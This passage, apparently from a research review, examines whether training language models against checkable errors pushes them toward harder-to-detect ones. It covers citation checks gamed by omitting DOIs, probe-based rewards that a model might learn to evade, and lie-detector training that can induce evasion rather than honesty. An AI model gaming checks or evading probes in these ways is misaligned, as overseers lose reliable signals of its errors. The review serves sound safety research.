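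Goyal did not measure relevance across all 40 questions, so we can't tell from one example how common this was. Some increase in real but off-topic references would be likely even if the model became no worse at choosing papers. Suppose half of the real references were off-topic both before and after training. Real but off-topic references would rise from about 7 to 12 in every 100 because more of the references were real. Useful references would rise by the same amount, and the total number of bad references would fall from about 93 to 88. The rise in off-topic references would be displacement by a strict count, but most readers would prefer the trained model.

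The model also learned to leave out DOIs, the codes that uniquely identify papers, and the share of references with one fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal interprets this as more careful citing, since the model often invented the codes. Leaving them out also removes the detail that is easiest to look up. Under the program's rules, a genuine paper with the wrong DOI seems to count as invented, so dropping the DOI could turn a failure into a success even if the cited paper stayed the same, and part of the measured gain may have come from this. A reader loses little when a false DOI disappears, but a developer should know how many of the newly accepted references would have passed before training if the program had ignored DOIs.

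### Rewards from inside the model

Some researchers hope to avoid the limits of external checks by using probes, small classifiers that, like the detector for invented entities, check the model's own activations for signs of error. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B. When one probe flagged a claim as a likely hallucination, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and that score was the main part of the reward.

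The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Most of the reduction came from correcting claims while the model was still writing. Without those corrections, the trained model produced 10% fewer hallucinations than the original. The 10% figure is more relevant here because it shows how training changed the model's uncorrected answers. The reward applied only to the corrections, so some of what the model learned apparently carried over to its ordinary answers.

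Gemini extracted an average of 63.4 claims from each of the trained model's ordinary answers and 63.6 from each of the original's, so the trained model did not get this result by saying less. If it had deleted doubtful claims or made them too vague to extract, the number would probably have fallen. In a separate comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so training does not seem to have made the writing worse.

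Using Gemini for the final count is better than using the probes, because Gemini's count could have revealed whether the model had merely learned to evade the probes. But Gemini also supplied the labels used to train the probes, and it extracted the claims in much the same way both times. If it tends to miss false explanations, the probes would tend to miss them too, and the final count would not reveal the problem. Prasad and colleagues checked some labels by hand, but testing whether training moves falsehoods into less detectable forms would require an unrelated grader or human experts, and separate counts for different kinds of error.

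A model might also learn to produce activations that the probes don't flag. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on an unchanged copy of the original model, but they acknowledge that a model trained for longer might still learn to evade them. Even an accurate probe can be unsafe to use as a reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) describes a probe that recognised correct arithmetic almost perfectly in a very small model, but performance collapsed when the probe was added to the reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) and *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) suggest that training with lie detectors can lead to honesty or evasion, depending on the detector's accuracy and how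 far training lets the model drift from its starting point.

### How directly each study tests displacement

A direct test would reward a model for avoiding checkable errors and count its hard-to-check errors separately. The table grades each study by how much of this test it carried out.

| Study | What training rewarded | Separate count of harder errors | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal | Citing papers that exist | No, only examples | High in design, but with very little data |
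| Wen and colleagues, programming | Passing two simple tests | Yes, wrong programs that people accepted | Fairly high, but for code |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Answers people would approve of | Yes, wrong answers that people accepted | Moderate |
| Prasad and colleagues | Fixing claims that a probe had flagged | No | Moderate |
| *Machine Bullshit* | User satisfaction | Yes, misleading language | Low to moderate |
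| Mahmoud and colleagues | Mostly the presence of content | No, only accuracy as a whole | Low to moderate |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | A probe's estimate of correct arithmetic | No | Low |

*ClaimDiff-RL* counted omissions separately in image captions, but no study in the table does the same for false explanations in written answers.

Researchers could start without training a new model. According to VeriScore, the released FactAlign model makes fewer unsupported claims than the model it started from. Experts could count the false explanations in both models' answers to the same difficult "why" questions. A few hundred claims from each model would be enough to reveal a large difference, but without a control copy the experts could not be sure that the factual reward had caused it.
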